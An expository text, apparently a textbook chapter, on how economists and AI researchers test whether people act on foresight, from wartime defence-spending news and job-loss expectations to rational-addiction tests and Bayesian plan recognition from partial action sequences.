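Ramey and Shapiro had found three moments when the magazine *Business Week* suddenly began to forecast much higher defence spending because of political events abroad. Ramey added a fourth, the attacks of September 11, 2001. The table compares these dates with the first large surprise in a VAR. The last column gives Ramey's later estimate of the news in the starting quarter, measured as the present value of all the extra spending people then expected, relative to a year's GDP.

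| Event | Quarter of the news | First large VAR surprise | News as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean War | 1950, third | 1951, first | 63% |
| Escalation in Vietnam | 1965, first | 1965, third | 0.3% |
| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | 1980, first | 1980, fourth | 6.4% |
| September 11 attacks | 2001, third | 2003, second | 0.9% |

The Korean War is the clearest case. In June 1950, before the North Korean invasion, *Business Week* expected defence spending to stay at about $15 billion a year. In August it forecast that spending would more than triple by fiscal year 1952, and by September its forecasts were accurate as far ahead as 1954. In the VAR, a large surprise appears in early 1951, although the magazine's readers had by then expected the increase for months. Forecasts for Vietnam were much less accurate and kept rising as the war went on, so news about spending on that war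 came in many small increments.

Ramey then used Granger's test to check whether earlier information could predict the VAR surprises, which it should not if they were true surprises. The war dates helped to predict the VAR surprises, at a significance level of 1.2%, but the VAR surprises did not help to predict the war dates. Professional economists' forecasts of federal spending also helped to predict the VAR surprises, at 3.2% for forecasts made one quarter ahead and 1.6% for those made four quarters ahead. Granger's test works well here because Ramey used it to show that some people had information that the VAR lacked, not to find out what causes what.

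For her most direct evidence, she deliberately moved each war date to the quarter of the first large VAR surprise and ran the same analysis again. Consumption and wages, which had fallen after the true dates, now rose. To see how this can happen, suppose households cut their spending by 2% when they hear of a war and then slowly return to normal. When military spending increases, their consumption is still 1% below normal but growing. An observer who starts measuring then sees consumption rise after government spending does, and may conclude that the spending made households feel richer.

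War dates don't distinguish large wars from small ones, so Ramey also built a series that measures the size of the news. She used *Business Week* and several newspapers to estimate how much the expected present value of defence spending changed in each quarter from 1939 to 2008. She mostly avoided official figures because officials had at times deliberately understated the cost of military action. Her estimates required many judgement calls, but adding errors to the size and timing of the news in simulations barely changed the results.

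After news of higher defence spending, GDP rises before government spending does, and both peak about six quarters after the news. Purchases of durable and non-durable goods fall, while spending on services rises. Ramey estimated that each dollar of government spending adds between $1.10 and $1.20 to GDP if the data include the Second World War, and $0.60 to $0.80 if they start in 1947. This figure, called the multiplier, is below one when private spending falls.

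Most of the information in the series comes from two wars. The news explains 55% of the variation in the growth of defence spending from 1947 onwards, but only 8% from 1955 onwards, after the Korean War. For the later period, Ramey measured surprises by the errors in professional forecasts and found that output fell after temporary increases in spending.

### Objections to the war evidence

Roberto Perotti, who had helped to develop the usual VAR, accepted that foresight could mislead it in theory but denied that it had done so in practice. In *Expectations and Fiscal Policy* (2011), he points out that Ramey compared a VAR of total government spending after 1947 with news-based estimates for defence or federal spending, often over different periods. When he applied both methods to the same years and type of spending, the results were virtually identical. This suggests that the years and the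 type of spending matter more than the date of the news, though it does not explain why consumption changed direction when Ramey moved the war dates.

Perotti also found that the fall in consumption depends on very few observations. It disappears if the analysis leaves out two quarters of the Second World War, when the government introduced rationing, or two quarters of the Korean War, when the Federal Reserve brought in rules to discourage purchases of durable goods. An observer who takes the fall as a sign that households foresaw higher taxes could therefore misread what they wanted. If households bought less because the government limited what they could buy, the fall is not evidence of their expectations or tastes.

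Perotti's third objection is that professional forecasters predicted the growth of federal spending so badly that their errors were almost the same as actual growth. Using the errors to measure surprise is therefore hardly different from using actual growth. Ramey's test shows that the forecasts contained some information that the VAR lacked, but Perotti's result suggests that it was not much.

Another approach keeps the VAR and builds anticipation into it. Mertens and Ravn (2010), in *Measuring the Impact of Fiscal Policy in the Face of Anticipation*, used economic theory to design a VAR estimator that allows for foresight. In the tax model above, the observer would use theory to choose the description in which old news matters most, although the other description fits the data equally well. Mertens and Ravn applied their estimator to US data and found no evidence that anticipation overturns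 the earlier VAR results. Tenhofen and Wolff (2010), in *Does anticipation of government spending matter?*, developed a different method for the same purpose and found that consumption falls after a rise in defence spending but increases after a rise in other government spending.

These findings may be compatible. Schools and roads benefit households more directly than tanks do, so an average over all government spending could show a rise in consumption even if military spending lowers it. But each method depends on an assumption about what people knew and when. Leeper and colleagues stress that estimates of this kind hold only for the pattern of news that the economist has assumed, and economists rarely have direct evidence of that pattern. Ramey's magazines required judgement to interpret, but they are at least a dated record of what people could have read.

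### Military spending that enters the accounts late

After news of a war, GDP rises before government spending does, and Ramey took this as a sign of foresight. Briganti, Brunet and Sellemi (2026), in *Why Does GDP Move Before Government Spending?*, argue that much of the lag comes from the way national accountants record military purchases. When a firm builds an aircraft for the government, the accountants count the unfinished aircraft as part of the firm's inventories. They record government spending only when the firm delivers the aircraft. The table follows a $100 million aircraft built in equal stages over four quarters.

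| Quarter | Change in inventories | Recorded government spending | Contribution to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$25m | $0 | $25m |
| 2 | +$25m | $0 | $25m |
| 3 | +$25m | $0 | $25m |
| 4 (delivery) | −$75m | $100m | $25m |

In this example, GDP rises in the first quarter because the firm is already working on a signed contract, but the government spending is not recorded until the fourth. An observer who dates the government's decision by recorded spending will place it too late, and may wrongly conclude that the firm anticipated it.

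Briganti and colleagues measured the delay using quarterly data they assembled on military contracts from 1947 to 2019. They found that contracts lead recorded military procurement by about three quarters. They also combined the contracts with annual budget data to make a broader series of spending authorisations that includes military pay and other costs.

A recording delay can hide information from the observer in the same way that foresight does. Let C be new contracts and G recorded spending, and suppose a share λ of each year's contracts enters the accounts one year late:

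G(t) = (1 − λ)C(t) + λC(t−1)

If λ is above one-half, older contracts have more weight than new ones, just as older tax news did, and the observer cannot recover surprises in contracts from past spending. Here (1 − λ)/λ replaces θ. Briganti and colleagues constrained the two shares to add up to one and estimated λ at 0.87 for contracts and 0.75 for authorisations.

The evidence for such a long delay is weaker than it appears from these figures. No direct contract data exist for 1947 to 1950, so Briganti and colleagues estimated contracts from the working hours of aircraft workers and from recorded procurement in the same quarter and the next four. Because these estimates are based partly on later spending, they are bound to help predict it. In data from 1956 onwards, which avoid this problem and the Korean War, λ is 0.57 for contracts (standard error 0.16) and 0.66 for authorisations (standard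 error 0.13). Both estimates are above one-half, but the standard errors are too large to be confident that the true values are.

The delay affects the estimated multiplier because the usual VAR leaves out production that takes place before delivery. Briganti and colleagues obtained multipliers of 0.5 to 0.8 from surprises in recorded spending. With surprises in authorisations, the multiplier was about 1.7 after one year and then declined towards one. The 1.7 figure is too high for most purposes, because output has already risen while little of the spending has been recorded. When they counted dollars authorised instead of dollars recorded, the multiplier started at 1.2, peaked at about 1.25 within a year and then drifted back towards one.

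### Telling foresight from late recording

The contract date distinguishes the two explanations. If production increases after the news but before the contract, the firm is acting on foresight. If it increases after the contract but before delivery, the firm is filling an order that has not yet appeared in the accounts.

In the aggregate data, contracts, authorisations and the working hours of aircraft workers all rise in the same quarter as Ramey's defence news. The early increase in GDP is concentrated in inventories. During military build-ups, the increase in manufacturers' inventories comes entirely from industries that receive military orders, such as aircraft and electronics. If firms throughout the economy were preparing for a boom, inventories should have risen in many more industries.

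Briganti and colleagues also held the news constant by isolating the part of authorisations that past data and Ramey's news series could not predict. Inventories still rose quickly after these surprises, to about 40% of the later peak in government spending. The surprises also helped to predict those in the usual VAR, at a significance level of 1.5% in the full data and 0.6% from 1956 onwards. Late recording therefore seems to be part of the explanation, separate from what the magazines reported.

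The reverse check, whether news helps to predict contracts, supports foresight. In data from 1947 onwards, the news series helps to predict contracts at a significance level well below 0.1%. It should not do so if late recording were the only explanation, because a contract's date does not depend on delivery. The evidence is weaker in data from 1956 onwards, with significance levels of 9.6% for contracts and 3% for authorisations. Briganti and colleagues regard foresight and late recording as complementary explanations.

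The inventory evidence cannot rule out that some contractors began work early because they expected an order. To check this, an observer would need individual firms' records showing the day each one hired workers or bought materials and the day it signed the contract, because quarterly totals put both dates in the same period.

The accounting delay does not affect data on household purchases, since shops sell goods to households directly. When the Korean War began, Americans rushed to buy durable goods because they remembered the rationing of World War II and feared it would return. An observer with only the spending data might think that the war had made people feel richer or want refrigerators more than before. Ramey could explain the purchases because she knew that the buyers feared rationing.

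## Job loss, training and smoking: testing whether individuals look ahead

National figures on refrigerator sales combine households that feared rationing with those that did not. Annual surveys of the same people show how each household changed, and some also record what its members expect. Economists use these surveys to test whether individuals look ahead, usually by checking whether their behaviour changes before an event such as a layoff or a tax rise.

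People may change their behaviour before an event without having foreseen it. A worker who spends less in the year before her factory closes may have heard that it would close. Or the factory's troubles may have already reduced her hours and pay. Economists call this second explanation selection, because the people who go through the event already differed from those who do not. Spending in her town may also have been falling for a decade for reasons unrelated to the factory.

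### Spending before a job loss

In *The Long-Run Consumption Effects Of Earnings Shocks*, Stephens (2001) used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of US families, and found that households reduced their consumption before the head of the household lost a job. He concluded that they were responding to a higher chance of job loss. But some people who lose a job have recently lost another, so their households may have been spending less because their income had already fallen.

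Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, used the same survey but kept only household heads who had a job in both previous years, which left 9,557 heads and about 65,000 yearly observations. When the head was about to become unemployed, the household's food spending fell by 2.7% relative to other households between the second-last and the last year of work. It fell by a further 7% to 8% when unemployment began. Income did not fall significantly beforehand, and the first estimate stayed at 2.7% when Hendren controlled for changes in household income.

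Hendren studied what workers knew using the Health and Retirement Study, which surveys Americans over 50. It asks workers for the percentage chance that they will lose their job in the next 12 months. The average answer was 15.7%, but only 3.1% of them lost their jobs. The answers still helped predict who would lose their job. Among workers with similar jobs, pay and backgrounds, those who gave an answer ten points higher were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to lose their job. About 2% of the workers who answered zero lost their job, compared with about 6% of those who answered 50%.

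Workers' husbands and wives also reacted to expected job loss. Normally 3.9% of spouses took up work between one survey and the next, about two years later. The share was two percentage points higher if the worker put the chance of job loss above 50% than if the worker put it at zero. The worker's answer from two years earlier had no detectable effect, which is evidence against selection. If people in insecure jobs simply tended to marry people who move in and out of work, the earlier answer should have predicted the spouse's move almost as well as the current one. The response was also just as strong among couples in which the worker kept the job, so those spouses cannot have been reacting to an actual job loss.

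Hendren set out to explain why companies do not sell insurance against unemployment. An insurer is an observer who lacks the actor's information. One US company began selling such policies in 2008 and stopped in 2009, and industry consultants blamed buyers who knew their own situation better than the company did. Hendren estimated that workers would pay up to about 60% above the fair price, but that insurers would have to charge at least 70% above it, and probably over 300%, to cover claims from customers who knew they were at risk.

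Foresight also affects estimates of how much a job loss costs a household. From the survey answers, Hendren calculated that about 80% of the information about a job loss arrives in the final year and about 10% in the year before. Comparing the final year of work with the first year of unemployment therefore misses part of the response. Dividing the usual estimates of 7% to 10% by 0.8 raises them to 8% to 13%.

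The early drop looks too large beside these figures. If households cut spending in proportion to the news, their spending should fall by about 1%, not 2.7%, in a year when they learn a tenth of the information. Hendren allows that money may be worth more, or less, to people when they are out of work, which would make the later drop a poor guide to what households lose. Sampling error could also explain the gap, because the 95% range for the early drop runs from 0.8% to 4.6%.

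Households that expect a job loss should also cut their spending less when it happens, since they have already cut back. The evidence for this is poor. Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, found that people's stated chances of losing their jobs predicted actual losses, but found little sign that households that expected the loss cut their consumption by less afterwards. *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending*, a 2021 discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, found that households reduce spending by about 9% when a member becomes unemployed, and its results also contradict the prediction that unexpected job losses lead to larger cuts.

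These results are easier to reconcile with Hendren's if the workers reported a higher chance of layoff than they believed. A worker who says the chance is 50% but believes it is 6% will be almost as surprised by a layoff as anyone else. If the full response to a layoff is a 10% cut in spending, this worker should have cut only about 0.6% in advance, too little for a survey of this size to detect. A worker who believes the chance is 50% should have made about half the cut already. We cannot tell from the answers alone which kind of worker gave them.

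Large purchases may be a more sensitive measure, because people can easily postpone them. Pettinicchi and Vellekoop (2019), in *Job Loss Expectations, Durable Consumption and Household Finances*, linked survey answers to administrative records and found that workers who thought they were more likely to lose their jobs bought cheaper cars and were less likely to buy new ones. But workers in insecure jobs may have other reasons to buy cheap cars, so this is less direct evidence than a change in the same household's spending over time.

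### The dip before training

In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter noticed that the earnings of people who entered training programmes fell sharply just before they enrolled. Economists now call this Ashenfelter's dip and usually explain it by selection.

The dip matters because many early evaluations compared trainees' earnings before and after the programme. According to *Methods Used to Evaluate Employment and Training Programs in the Past*, evaluators tended to count a programme as a success if its trainees' earnings rose by more than those of workers in general. But people often enrol when their earnings are unusually low, for example after losing a job, and many would have recovered without any help.

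Deliberate waiting would produce the same dip, but news of the course would then be the cause. A worker who hears in January that a course starts the following January may turn down a steady job she would soon have to leave, and take odd jobs until the course begins.

Suppose a worker usually earns $20,000 a year, but earns $14,000 in the year before a short course and $21,000 in the year after it. The effect of the course depends on what she would have earned without it.

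| Reason for the dip | Earnings in the later year without the course | Effect of the course on later earnings | Effect of the course on earnings in the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck that lasts one year | $20,000 | +$1,000 | $0 |
| Bad luck, half of which carries over | $17,000 | +$4,000 | $0 |
| Bad luck that is permanent | $14,000 | +$7,000 | $0 |
| Waiting for the course | $20,000 | +$1,000 | −$6,000 |

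Comparing the worker's earnings in the years before and after the course gives a gain of $7,000, which is correct only if her bad luck is permanent. If she was waiting for the course, it cost her $6,000 in earnings before it started, and she needs six years of higher earnings to recover that.

An evaluator might try to solve the problem by comparing trainees with workers whose earnings also fell to $14,000 but who did not enrol. If half of their bad luck carries over, these workers will earn $17,000 in the later year. They are a good comparison for a trainee who had the same kind of bad luck, but not for one who was waiting for the course and could have gone back to earning $20,000 at any time. If she earns $21,000 in the later year, the evaluator would credit the course with $4,000 instead of $1,000, and might also wrongly conclude that she had lost interest in steady work.

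Ashenfelter and Card (1985), in *Using the Longitudinal Structure of Earnings to Estimate the Effect of Training Programs*, studied trainees under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act, a US federal programme of the 1970s. They found that the trainees differed from other workers in their permanent level of earnings, in temporary setbacks and in the trend of their earnings. They were less able to determine when people had decided to enrol. Assuming that men enrolled because their earnings were low in the year before training, the programme raised their earnings by about $300 a year. The estimates for women were larger and depended less on such assumptions.

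A lottery among applicants would give a better estimate of the course's effect on later earnings, because the losers' earnings would show what the winners would have earned without it. It would not show how much applicants lost by waiting for the course, since winners and losers would both have waited. To estimate that loss, the evaluator could compare a course that opened without warning and filled its places at once. Nobody could have waited for it, so any dip in its trainees' earnings beforehand would have another cause.

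### Smokers and next year's prices

Smoking gives economists a test of foresight in which selection matters less, because the event is a price rise that individual smokers do not choose. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a theory of rational addiction, which assumes that people know a product is addictive and consider this when deciding how much to use. It also assumes that the more people have smoked, the more they enjoy another cigarette, even though past smoking harms them. A cigarette today is therefore worth more to people who expect to be smoking next year, so people who expect cigarettes to become expensive have a reason to cut down now.

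In the simplest version, past smoking affects tastes for only one year. Write c(t) for consumption in year t and p(t) for the price. Then

c(t) = a + θc(t−1) + βθc(t+1) − bp(t)

Here θ measures how strongly the habit links one year to the next, and β is the discount factor. Smokers who ignore the future have a β of zero, so next year's consumption drops out of the equation.

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested this with US state data from 1955 to 1985. They could not put next year's consumption directly into a regression, because anything that makes people smoke more this year, such as a fashion, may last into the next. They therefore used only the part of next year's consumption that prices could predict. In effect, they found that people smoke less this year if the price rises next year. They also estimated that a lasting price rise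 reduces smoking by almost twice as much in the long run as in the short run, as we would expect of a habit.

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, doubted that smokers could have known next year's prices. Prices within a state change mostly because its cigarette tax changes, and legislatures passed only eight of 160 tax increases between 1973 and 1996 at least a year in advance. This year's smoking could also be related to next year's price without anyone looking ahead, if taxes rise fastest in the states where smoking is declining fastest. When Gruber and Köszegi repeated the analysis with taxes in place of prices and allowed each state its own trend, the result changed sign.

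They proposed a test based on the dates of tax laws. For each state they recorded the month when the legislature passed a tax increase and the month when it took effect. In 68 cases at least one full month lay between the two, and the longest gap was seven months. During the gap smokers could know about the increase but did not yet have to pay it.

The first data set recorded monthly cigarette sales by wholesalers, which rose before a tax increase. In November 1988, for example, California announced that its tax would go from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales rose from 6.7 packs per person in November to 8.7 in December as people stocked up, then fell to about 6. An observer with only the sales record might conclude that Californians had developed a stronger taste for smoking just before the tax went up.

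Gruber and Köszegi measured smoking itself from birth certificates, which record how much the mother smokes. With about four million births a year, they could calculate average smoking for most states in every month from 1989 to 1996. Mothers smoked less once a tax increase had become law but before it took effect, even though the same news raised cigarette purchases. The estimates imply that news of a 25-cent tax reduced smoking by about 0.09 cigarettes a day per mother, from an average of 1.9. The effect was about a fifth smaller when the model allowed each state its own trend, but it remained significant.

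Price data suggest that shops did not cause the fall in smoking by raising their prices early. After Alaska passed a 70-cent tax in May 1997 that took effect in October, the price of a pack rose by 4 cents in the third quarter and 88 cents in the fourth. Publicity about the tax might instead have made mothers less willing to admit that they smoked. Gruber and Köszegi offer some evidence against this. They found that the size of the coming increase mattered and the mere fact of an increase did not, but they concede that larger increases may attract more publicity. Their result applies only to women who had just given birth, who are less likely to smoke than other adults and have unusual reasons to stop.

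The finding rules out smokers who ignore the future, but it does not show that smokers are doing what they want. Gruber and Köszegi built a second model in which smokers look ahead but are time-inconsistent. They plan to quit next year, then put it off again when next year comes. These smokers also cut down when they hear of a tax. The data could not distinguish this model from Becker and Murphy's because their predictions are so similar, but the models differ about what smokers want. In Becker and Murphy's model, a tax stops people from smoking as much as they would like, whereas in the second it helps them carry out their own plans. The best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher in the second model.

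Surveys give some support to the second model. Among US high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of that group had quit by then. Some adults who want to quit use penalties to control themselves. In one study, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. A person who was sure of carrying out a plan would not need such a penalty.

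### Why milk looks addictive

In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied Becker and colleagues' addiction test to milk, which should show no addiction if the test works. In annual Canadian data, milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive, and milk appeared to be more addictive than cigarettes.

The main reason is serial correlation, the tendency of a series to stay high after a high year and low after a low one. Suppose that milk consumption, measured from its average, follows

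c(t) = 0.9c(t−1) + e(t)

where e is an unpredictable change in taste. Nobody in this example looks ahead. But if people take to milk this year, most of them will still be drinking it next year, so next year's consumption contains information about this year's change in taste. A regression of this year's consumption on last year's and next year's therefore gives each a coefficient of about 0.50. (If ρ replaces 0.9, both coefficients are ρ/(1+ρ²).) Read as rational addiction, these numbers describe a strong habit and a discount factor of one, so the milk drinkers seem to care about next year as much as this year.

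Becker and colleagues used prices to avoid this problem. This correction works only if next year's price predicts next year's consumption well and is unrelated to this year's tastes. Canadian milk data begin in 1961, so Auld and Grootendorst had only about forty observations, and the correction can be weak with so few. Prices also respond to demand. If a diet fad raises the demand for milk for several years, it may raise the price too, and next year's price will then reflect a fad that began this year. In simulations, Auld and Grootendorst found that false signs of addiction were likely if consumption had high serial correlation, or if even a small part of the variation in prices came from demand. They concluded that researchers will often be unable to distinguish rational addiction from serial correlation using national time series.

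Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, argue that the fault lies in the equation. An optimal plan has to satisfy it, but so do countless other paths along which consumption explodes. They solved the model for the one stable path, which removes next year's consumption and leaves next year's price:

c(t) = a + λc(t−1) + φ₁p(t−1) + φ₂p(t) + φ₃p(t+1)

A positive λ shows only that consumption is persistent. The test of foresight is whether φ₃ differs from zero. It can be negative if people cut down in advance or positive if they stock up. In simulations of consumers with persistent habits and no foresight, the new equation correctly gave a φ₃ of about zero. Dragone and Raggi then applied it to the same Canadian data.

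| Product | Coefficient on last year's consumption (λ) | Coefficient on next year's price (φ₃) | Standard error of φ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.88 | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.77 | +0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.83 | +0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.75 | +0.136 | 0.120 |

Only cigarettes pass the test, and Dragone and Raggi conclude that the paradox is an artefact of the old equation. The result for milk is less decisive than that conclusion implies. The milk estimate is twice the size of the cigarette estimate and is insignificant because it is so imprecise. It is hard to believe that Canadians stock up on milk a year ahead, but the regression does not rule it out.

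Gruber and Köszegi's objection also applies to the cigarette result. Dragone and Raggi report that adding time trends made little difference, but the equation still assumes that smokers know next year's price. If governments or manufacturers raise prices because smoking is falling, the fall will come before the price increase even if no smoker foresaw the increase.

### The assumption of no anticipation

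Gruber and Köszegi point out that economists in other fields read the same evidence in the opposite way. If a policy seems to have an effect before it starts, they usually conclude that the study is flawed. Many policy studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place that adopted the policy with the change in a place that did not. This method assumes that the two places would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and that the policy does not affect behaviour before it begins, an assumption called no anticipation.

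Suppose a state passes a cigarette tax in March that takes effect in July. Average smoking is 10.0 cigarettes a day in February, 9.6 in June and 9.2 in October. In a neighbouring state without a new tax, it stays at 10.0 throughout. These figures support three estimates of the tax's effect by October.

| Explanation of the fall before July | October figure compared with | Estimated effect of the tax |
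|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the tax, and over by June | June | −0.4 |
| Smokers responded to the new law | February | −0.8 |
| Smoking was already falling by 0.1 a month | Continuation of the trend | 0 |

In 2015, Anup Malani and Julian Reif examined this choice using US legal reforms that limited what people could win in lawsuits. They noted that economists who see an early change usually suspect that the policy was a response to events, although many economic theories predict that people will act in advance. The reforms were not aimed at doctors, but doctors could see them coming and take them into account when deciding where to practise. Treating the early change in the number of doctors as anticipation doubled the estimated effect of the reforms. This doubling results from assuming anticipation, so it is not evidence that doctors anticipated the reforms. Better support for anticipation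 is that legislators had little reason to time these reforms according to the supply of doctors.

Later methods make the assumption easier to see. In 2021, Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a widely used version of difference-in-differences in which the analyst states how far ahead people could have acted and measures the effect from the last period before that. If smokers had at most four months' notice of the July tax, the analyst would start from February and get −0.8. A longer window allows for earlier anticipation, but it also gives the two states more time to diverge for other reasons.

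In 2023, Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed reporting a range instead. The analyst assumes that any drift after the policy is no larger than the drift before it. In the example, smoking in the two states drifted apart by 0.4 between February and June, so the effect from June to October lies between −0.8 and 0. That range contains all three estimates, and narrowing it requires information about what smokers knew.

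### Separating foresight from selection and slow trends

Suppose workers' spending falls in the months before a factory closes. Foresight, selection and a slow trend have different implications for when spending falls and for whom.

| | The workers had news of the closure | The factory had already cut their hours | Local spending was in long decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| When spending starts to fall | When they hear | When their hours fall | Years earlier |
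| Workers who lose their jobs without having heard | No early fall | Early fall | Early fall |
| Workers who hear of a closure that never happens | Early fall | Only if their hours fell too | The same decline as before |

A dated announcement is most useful for testing foresight when the amount of notice varies. If one state gives smokers two months' notice of a tax and another gives six, smokers who look ahead should start to cut down two months before the first tax and six months before the second. There is no reason to expect a slow trend to change direction in either month. The date on which a bill becomes law can still be too late a starting point, because smokers may have followed the debate.

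Asking people what they expect is most useful before their behaviour changes. For example, while workers' earnings are still normal, an interviewer could ask whether they plan to enrol in training. If those who plan to enrol then earn less, they may be waiting for the course. Workers who had no such plan but enrol after a bad year probably had bad luck. The interviewer would still need to know why earnings fell, since workers may plan to retrain because they can tell that their trade is declining.

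When nobody recorded workers' expectations, it can help to compare workers who were warned of a layoff with workers who were not. US federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so an observer could compare firms just above that size with firms just below it. If workers' spending falls before layoffs only at the larger firms, the notice is the likely reason. An equal fall at both may reflect falling pay or a local decline, but workers at the smaller firms may also have heard rumours and cut back without official notice.

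## Recognising a plan from its first steps

Plan recognition, also called goal recognition, means inferring an actor's goal or plan from a partial sequence of actions. It assumes that people look ahead, which is what the tests on workers and smokers were designed to check. If someone fills a large pot with water, puts it on the stove and takes out a colander, an observer can guess that they are making pasta before any pasta appears.

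The observer explains each step by the later state that it makes easier to reach, which may mean in less time, over a shorter distance or with fewer actions. Nothing that happened earlier in the kitchen explains why the person took out the colander. The later state does not cause the step, just as rain does not cause umbrella sales the day before.

### From plan libraries to planners

Early programs compared the actor's steps with a plan library, a list of known plans and the steps in each. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) gives a 1986 paper by Henry Kautz and James Allen as the example of this approach. In a library of kitchen plans, boiling water might be a step in making both pasta and tea, so both remain possible when the actor boils water. Taking out a colander rules out tea, because that step appears only under pasta. But someone has to write the library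 first, and the program cannot recognise a plan that is missing from it.

In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library of plans with a planner, a program that finds a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The observer supplies the starting situation, the available actions and a list of possible goals. A goal stays on the list if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed steps in order, possibly with steps in between that the observer missed.

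In one example, six lettered blocks are stacked in the order S, T, A, R, E, Y from top to bottom. The actor will build a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray", also from top to bottom. The observer sees the actor lift T off A, later lift R off E, and then pick T up from the table. The first two moves fit all three words. Picking T up again makes sense only for "tray", which has T at the top, since "year" has no T and "yeast" has it at the bottom.

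This rule assumes that the actor never wastes a move, so a single unnecessary step can rule out every goal on the list, including the true one.

### The cost of the observed steps

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no rule with probabilities. For each goal G, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed steps O and the cheapest plan that avoids them, meaning that it does not contain all of them in that order. The formula uses the difference between the two costs:

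Δ = cost of the cheapest plan for G that includes O − cost of the cheapest plan for G that avoids O

P(O | G) = 1/(1 + e^(βΔ))

If Δ is negative, the plan that includes the steps has a lower cost than the plan that avoids them, so someone with that goal would probably take them. The rationality parameter β measures how strongly costs influence the actor. When β is large, the actor almost always follows the lower-cost plan, and when it is zero, costs make no difference. The observer then uses Bayes' rule, multiplying each P(O | G) by the prior probability of the goal and scaling the results to sum to one.

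Suppose a woman starts at (0,0), the south-west corner of a town whose streets form a grid. She may be going to a café at (4,0), four blocks east, or to a library at (0,4), four blocks north. The observer sees her walk two blocks east. Each block costs 1, β is 1 and the two goals have equal priors.

| Goal | Cheapest route with the two steps | Cheapest route without them | Δ | Probability of the steps given the goal | Probability of the goal given the steps |
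|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.88 | 98% |
| Library | 8 | 4 | +4 | 0.02 | 2% |

She would have to go one block north, four east and one south to reach the café without those two steps. She would have to walk two blocks back to reach the library after taking them. The probability that she is going to the café is already 88% after her first step.

The answer depends on β and the priors, and the observer has to choose both. If β is 0.25, so that she often takes roundabout routes, the probability of the café falls from 98% to 70%. If β is 1 but she goes to the library nine days out of ten, the probability is 84%.

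The extra distance needed to avoid the steps helps distinguish between goals that fit them equally well. Suppose the list also includes a park at (4,4). Walking two blocks east is on a shortest route to both the park and the café, so Ramírez and Geffner's earlier rule would keep both. But a route to the park that started north would be just as short, so for the park Δ is zero and the steps have a probability of 0.5. With three goals and equal priors, the café gets 63%, the park 36% and the library 1%.

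The 50% figure for the park is too high, since only 15 of the 70 shortest routes to it (21%) start with two blocks east. The formula compares only the best plan of each kind and does not add up the alternatives. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this approximation, which keeps the calculation down to two runs of a planner for each goal.

A simple example shows the advantage of probabilities. A walker on an 11-by-11 grid takes an indirect route to one of six goals. The earlier rule would reject all six. Under the new formula, goals A, B and C are the most probable for the first three steps, C and D are the most probable after seven, and the true goal, E, is clearly the most probable after eleven.

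Ramírez and Geffner also tested the method on six sets of problems. In one set, the actor was building one of 20 words from blocks. With a planner that always finds an optimal plan, the true word was among those rated most likely in every problem, even when the observer saw only a tenth of the actions. An average of six words tied for first place at that stage, and 2.2 when the observer saw half the actions. This planner took about 20 minutes per problem. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but with a tenth of the actions it never rated the true word among the most likely. In four of the six sets, the simulated actors followed optimal plans, so those tests show little about how well the method works for people who take detours.

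### How people infer goals from movement

Psychologists have compared this kind of reasoning with human judgements. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible goals, A, B and C, in view. They told participants that each dot was an alien heading for a goal. The animation stopped before the dot arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

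Inverse planning uses a model of planning to infer goals. The model gives the probability of each path for each goal, and Bayes' rule turns these into probabilities of each goal given the observed path. Baker and colleagues compared three versions of inverse planning against a simple rule that uses only the dot's latest move. In a second experiment, another 16 participants saw a longer stretch of the path and rated what the goal had been at an earlier point. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings, where 1 is perfect.

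| What the model assumes | Correlation with judgements during the movement | Correlation with judgements in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change along the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A final goal, possibly with a subgoal before it | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| The goal is whatever the latest move points to | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The simple rule does almost as well as the best model because the latest move usually points to the goal. Their predictions differ when the latest move is ambiguous but the earlier path is not. In some mazes, a gap in a wall gave a short cut to B. If the dot went around the wall instead, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the dot's latest moves fitted both equally well. They seem to have reasoned that a dot heading for B would have used the gap. Under the simple rule, A and B were almost equally likely.

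People were also more willing to infer a change of goal when judging in hindsight. The probability of a goal change after any one move that best fitted their judgements was 0.25 for those made during the movement and 0.65 for those made afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest that the hindsight task may have encouraged this by having people judge goals at different points along the same path.

These experiments show how people infer goals, but not how often they are right about real actors, because the experimenters designed the paths. The models also assume that the actor can see the whole maze. This makes the actor's beliefs match the observer's, which is seldom true outside a laboratory.

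### What pauses reveal

Two people can make the same moves in the same order and still reveal different goals by how long they hesitate. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a guard who watches a person on camera approach a locked conference room next to a lounge. If the person stops at the door for a long time before going on to the lounge, they probably wanted to enter the conference room, whereas someone who walks straight past probably wanted the lounge all along.

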